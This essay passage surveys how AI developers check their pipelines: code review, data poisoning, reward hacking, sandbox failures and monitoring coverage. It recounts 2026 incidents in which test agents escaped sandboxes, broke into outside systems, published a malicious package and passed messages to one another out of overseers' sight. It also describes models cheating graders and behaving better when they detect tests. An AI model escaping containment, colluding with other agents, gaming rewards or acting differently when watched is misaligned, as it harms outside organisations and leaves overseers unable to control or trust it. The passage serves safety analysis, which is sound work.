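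Most of the five models were small, and the researchers chose difficult faults, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest current models. The comparison still suggests the easy precaution of generating tests from the specification before the model has seen any code. This does not help if the model misreads the specification the same way when it writes the tests and when it writes the code.

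Similarly, a second AI reviewer helps less if it tends to miss the same faults as the first. Two reviewers that each catch 60% of faults will together catch 84% if their misses are independent, but only 60% if they always miss the same ones. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a model from the same family as the one that wrote the code is likely to share its blind spots, especially without a specification to check the code against. Song (2026) tested part of this theoretical argument in *When Does a Second Model Help?*

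Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6. A third of the pieces were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by Opus in fresh sessions together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But this combination did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one.

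This is a single-author preprint, and Song could not fully verify the records of the same-model reviews. Because the errors were planted, the experiment measures how much reviewers overlap, but not how often a model overlooks the mistakes it naturally makes. A reviewer can also damage correct code, so *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) judges reviews by whether the final program is more correct and counts the errors that reviewers introduce.

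AI reviewers are quickly getting better at finding bugs that people have confirmed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested them on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects that had each introduced a known bug. The best reviewer, using Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments, compared with 47.7% for a model released five months earlier. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging, but only 64.2% of those discovered later. People and AI may therefore tend to miss some of the same bugs, perhaps because those bugs are harder to find.

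AI reviewers did much worse on 800 changes from a large company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. They were also weaker on large changes. The open-source changes date from 2015 to 2026, so many of the bugs predate AI coding agents, and the results do not show how well a model finds faults in code it wrote.

A team can measure this on its own code by having people review a random sample of the changes that passed the AI check. In the queue example, about 2.5% of those changes would be faulty, and a human reviewer would catch 60% of the faults. At ten reviews a day, reviewers would find about three faults in 20 working days. That is too few for a reliable estimate, because the expected number could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. In six months they would find about 18, which would narrow the range to between 11 and 28. They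 would still not find the faults that both they and the AI check miss.

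## Which parts of AI development to check first

Code review covers only part of what an AI company has to check. The company collects training data, and training code uses it to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, grading code scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In many of these tasks, the model works as an agent that runs programs in a sandbox, an isolated computer meant to limit what the agent can reach. Evaluation software measures what the model can do and how safely it behaves. Deployment software connects the finished model to users, and monitoring software checks for signs of problems at every stage.

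| Component | What a fault or compromise could do | How far it would spread | When someone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Teach the model errors or a hidden behaviour | Every model trained on the data | Possibly never, if the behaviour has a rare trigger |
| Training code | Train the model wrongly, or run an attacker's program on the training machines | Every model from that run, and the machines themselves | Hours after a crash, but perhaps months after a subtle error |
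| Reward and grading code | Reward the model for cheating | The model, and any model it later helps to train | Weeks or months |
| Evaluation software | Make a dangerous model look safe | Every decision based on the test | When the model behaves differently in use |
| Test environments and their network isolation | Let agents reach real systems | The company's own network and other organisations | Minutes with live monitoring, months without it |
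| Stored weights | Give a thief the model without its safeguards | Anyone the thief shares it with, permanently | Perhaps only when a copy appears |
| Deployment software | Switch off safeguards or expose users' data | All users at once | Hours if users complain, longer if the fault is silent |
| Monitoring | Let other failures continue | Everything it should be watching | When someone tests it, or another failure comes to light |

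Faults in the training data, training code and grading code end up in the weights. Engineers cannot find and correct them there as they would a faulty line of code, so repairing them usually requires more training.

### Faults that training builds into the model

In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in a model's training data to teach it a hidden behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute reported in October 2025 that about 250 such documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a chosen phrase. The number needed was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the larger model had trained on more than 20 times as much data. Gibberish does little harm, and the experiment does not show whether 250 documents could teach a more dangerous behaviour or affect a much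 larger model.

Even so, the result suggests that reading a random sample of the data is a poor defence. If 250 poisoned documents are hidden among 250 million, a team that reads 10,000 documents has a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one. For a 95% chance, it would have to read about 3 million. The team would probably do better to restrict which sources it collects from.

Training on text written by other models can also pass on unwanted behaviour. In a 2025 experiment on "subliminal learning", a model trained only on number sequences picked up a preference from the model that had generated them. This happened when both had started from the same base model. A company that discovers a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developers' intentions, therefore needs to know what that model has produced. OpenAI recommends tracking every later use of such a model, including data generation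 and grading, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report.

Training code usually relies on software that engineers download from public sites. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* describes an attack through Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data. The malicious project used OpenAI's name, so researchers who came across it could reasonably have assumed that OpenAI had published it.

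Grading code can do serious damage even without an attacker. If a grader gives high marks for cheating, training makes cheating more common, a problem known as reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a software package. It found a way to reach the original, copied it into its answer and got a high reward. Training reinforced this kind of cheating, which became more frequent during one run. The resulting model later caused most of the damage in OpenAI's July 2026 security incident.

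OpenAI says only that the reinforced cheating may have contributed to the model's later behaviour. To find out how much, someone would have to repeat the training with corrected graders. OpenAI identified the pattern when it reviewed its records after the incident, although the training had begun in May and June.

Faulty evaluation code misleads the people who decide whether to release a model. The OpenAI audit mentioned earlier found problems in most of the difficult coding tasks it examined from a widely used benchmark. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's warning that scores may also depend on whether questions are multiple-choice and on the order of the options. A test that counts only refusals would give full marks to a model that refuses to talk to someone in a suicidal crisis.

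### Test environments that failed to contain agents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents taking cybersecurity tests had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' systems. These cases are the best public evidence of the harm a failure in a test environment can cause.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude attacked real organisations during testing. It attributes them to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a firm that ran some of Anthropic's tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines did have access. In the most serious incident, Claude gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published a malicious software package on a public site. The package was available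 for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

The earliest incident dates from April, but Anthropic found all three only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. Six of the 141,006 test runs it searched were involved, so a reader checking 1,000 at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one. Trying to open an outside connection from a test machine would have exposed the problem without anyone reading the runs.

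OpenAI's failure was harder to prevent. The company had tested its sandbox, but the sandbox let agents use an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents found previously unknown flaws in this service, used it to reach the internet and eventually broke into Hugging Face. They also left messages for one another there, so agents that were supposed to work separately could share what they had found.

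Like the build tool in the earlier example, the package service did a routine job, but many sandboxes could reach it and it could reach the internet. An engineer who asked what an attacker could do with it would have rated it critical.

Large numbers of agents also make rare weaknesses likely to matter. If each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If the agents can exchange messages, that one can then tell the others how to get out the same way.

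Some of the agents' persistence came from the test itself. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have had no known solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Before the test, OpenAI could have removed the unsolved tasks or confirmed that each had a solution. Many agents also continued their attack after finding the right answer, because the test's public documentation described a stricter grader than the one OpenAI was using.

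As in several of the earlier disasters, someone had seen part of the problem in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. A team at the company had noticed forbidden internet access in late May. When the package service broke down in early July, the people who responded did not know how significant that was. They rebuilt it, and by 8 July agents had regained internet access. The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first unauthorised access.

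OpenAI had software that monitored a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but had not switched it on for these tests. When the company later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded version, the software raised an alert at the point about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay was an easy test, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

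For a team deciding what to improve, coverage may matter more than accuracy. Suppose a monitor runs on only half of the tests and catches 99% of the escapes in those tests. It catches 49.5% of all escapes. Making it perfect would raise that to 50%, while running it on 90% of the tests would raise it to 89%.

### An illustrative ranking

To rank these components, a planner needs to estimate how likely each one is to fail by accident or be compromised, and how large the loss would be. Nobody has reliable figures, so the numbers in the following table are assumptions about a hypothetical company, with losses in arbitrary units. The accident figure is the chance of a serious fault within a year, and the compromise figure is the chance that a determined outsider would succeed in breaching the component.

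| Component | Accident: chance | Loss | Expected loss | Compromise: chance | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test environments | 50% | 100 | 50 | 10% | 150 | 15 |
| Grading code | 80% | 50 | 40 | 5% | 400 | 20 |
| Monitoring | 40% | 60 | 24 | 5% | 200 | 10 |
| Evaluation software | 60% | 30 | 18 | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Deployment software | 50% | 20 | 10 | 10% | 300 | 30 |
| Training code | 30% | 30 | 9 | 10% | 500 | 50 |
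| Training data | 30% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 200 | 60 |
| Stored weights | 1% | 500 | 5 | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |

The loss for monitoring is the extra harm that other failures do while nobody is watching.

The order changes almost completely between the two kinds of failure. Stored weights move from last to first, because a company is unlikely to publish its weights by mistake but a thief would want them. Training data rises from seventh to second, because anyone can put a document on the web. Test environments drop from first to sixth, because an outsider who broke into one would find mostly fictional companies and invented secrets.

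Some of these positions depend heavily on a single guess. If the chance of accidentally releasing the weights were 10% instead of 1%, weights would tie for first place among accidents. A chance that high isn't absurd. Shazhaev (2026), in *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week*, describes how a configuration error left nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's internal files open to the public. Five days later, a routine update exposed source code for the company's coding tool. Weights would drop below training data, however, if better security cut a thief's chance of success below 6%.

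The table also covers only outside attackers. The agents in OpenAI's tests behaved more like inside attackers, searching for weak points and trying again after the company closed one. If the planner counts the model as a possible attacker and raises the chance of compromise for test environments from 10% to 90%, the expected loss rises to 135 and test environments rank first for both kinds of failure. Counting the model as a possible attacker is the most important judgement in the ranking, and the events of 2026 support it for highly capable models.

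Where to spend the next hour of checking depends on how quickly checking reduces expected loss, as well as on a component's rank. If a day spent trying to connect from test machines to the internet halved the chance of an accidental opening, it would remove 25 units of expected loss. A day spent reading randomly chosen training documents would remove almost none, although poisoned data ranks second among compromises.

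### What developers say they check first

Before the 2026 incidents, OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, graded whole models by the severity of the harm they could do, rather than grading the components used to make them. A model whose dangerous abilities reach the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

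The July incident happened during development, in tests with reduced safeguards, and the model most responsible was never meant for release. OpenAI did not conclude until 7 August that a different model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* mainly covers models in external use and includes internal use only in some cases.

Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which reached version 3.0 in February 2026. It calls for a risk report every three to six months and for security against the company's own staff. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

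OpenAI has since set out more specific priorities for RL training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that a company should have structured safety documents before it continues any RL run on a frontier model. Ideally these would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists the main recommendations:

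- **Training data:** use both AI agents and people to review it.
- **Grading code:** penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide its intentions there.
- **Sandboxes:** attack them repeatedly with versions of the model from the training run itself, and test every service that the model could touch.
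- **Records:** store transcripts of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring:** alert a person on call and pause the run automatically before it does harm.

IT之家 adds that several senior managers should review each safety case and that any one of them should be able to stop the run. These guidelines apply only to RL training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also covers later stages. It says that the company relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, then more on the model's own good behaviour and on controls in the surrounding software as the model gains wider access.

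Government advice is moving in the same direction. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models. AISI plans to work with the industry to develop good practice but does not intend to impose requirements.

### What they have shown they do

OpenAI's clearest action was to pause RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the added urgency to the July incident and to early evidence about Astra's abilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), many other tasks stayed on hold until engineers could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI applied the strictest controls to Astra and other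 cybersecurity work.

OpenAI also extended monitoring to all RL training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. This adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. In September, a model in training got past a faulty network setting and reached the internet. Business Today reports that the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began to examine the alert three minutes later. This is better evidence for the monitoring than the replay was, because nobody knew in advance what to look for. But it also shows that OpenAI's network isolation still had a gap more than three months after the first escape.

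By November, OpenAI had decided to train frontier models without live internet access and was continuously having its strongest models try to escape. That month, Ryan reports, Anthropic said it had temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access and had added live monitoring to web-search tests that still need it.

Nearly all of this comes from the companies themselves. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, independently investigated the agents' behaviour in the July incident, but Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* notes that much safety testing still takes place inside the companies. In thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned, says that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". He saw the process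 closely through his job, but his remark is general and doesn't identify which checks were missing. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi thought OpenAI's safety-case guidelines would be a great improvement if the company fully carried them out.

OpenAI acted on isolation and monitoring before most other things. This order fits the illustrative ranking for accidents, and it also fits the ranking for compromise if the model counts as a possible attacker. These accounts include less about protection against theft and data poisoning. Companies may give that protection lower priority, but they also have good reason not to publish details of how they protect their weights.

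### How far the rules carry over

A trained network has no modules that engineers can list, specify and grade separately, as they do with aircraft software. Its behaviour comes from all the weights together, so nobody can put some of them at level A and the rest at level D. Further training can also change behaviour that earlier tests covered. A planner therefore has to treat the whole network as one component and try to keep it outside the trusted core, as aircraft designers do by putting monitors around machine-learned parts.

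Testing that component is difficult because it may behave differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1 in 100 real tasks but on only 1 in 10,000 tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests and treats the rest as real tasks, its measured failure rate will be about 0.11%, or one-ninth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

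Testing a model without its deployment software can also overstate the danger. OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get. A test without these would correctly describe the danger inside the laboratory but greatly overstate the danger to users. Because safety can depend so much on the deployment software, a fault there is more serious than it looks.

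Early in its run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a malicious package would be wrong on the real internet, then wrongly persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A model trained and tested mostly in artificial settings may carry that assumption into real ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also reports that limited internal use revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed.

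The expected-loss rule also needs a figure for the worst loss. Some people who work on AI think that losing control of an advanced system could kill everyone, while others think this is too speculative to plan for. Suppose a planner adds a one-in-a-million chance of a loss of a billion units to one component in the illustrative table. That adds 1,000 to its expected loss, ten times the table's highest figure for an outside attack, so the component ranks first regardless of the other numbers. People who disagree about whether to include that loss will not agree on a ranking. They may still agree on particular checks, such as looking for open network connections, which are worth closing on either view.

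Components also change much faster in AI development than in aviation. If each week's changes have a 2% chance of opening a new gap in the isolation, a test environment that starts out secure has a 22% chance of a gap after 12 weeks and 65% after a year. A simple automatic check after every change would then be worth more than a thorough annual audit. OpenAI's rebuilt package service lasted at most a few days.

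Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raises a more basic objection. He argues that high-reliability engineering depends on engineers knowing what the system should do. Bridge designers know what loads a bridge must carry and can test whether it carries them. Nobody can write a comparable specification for a general-purpose AI agent, because people want it to handle situations they haven't thought of. OpenAI concedes part of this, saying that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

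The usual reply is that engineers can still specify the software around the model. They can require that no program in a test environment opens an outside connection, that the weights never leave certain machines, and that no agent runs without a monitor. Each requirement is definite enough that a test can reveal a violation, and in some cases a proof could establish that it holds. Anthropic's tests violated the first requirement for about three months, and engineers could have checked it without a theory of how Claude makes decisions.

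Formal verification works well for isolation, storage and monitoring coverage. It works less well for grading code, which is ordinary software but has to decide whether the model did what people wanted. A programmer can prove that a grader gives full marks only when an answer passes certain tests. If those tests also accept copied work, training will reward copying even though the proof is valid.
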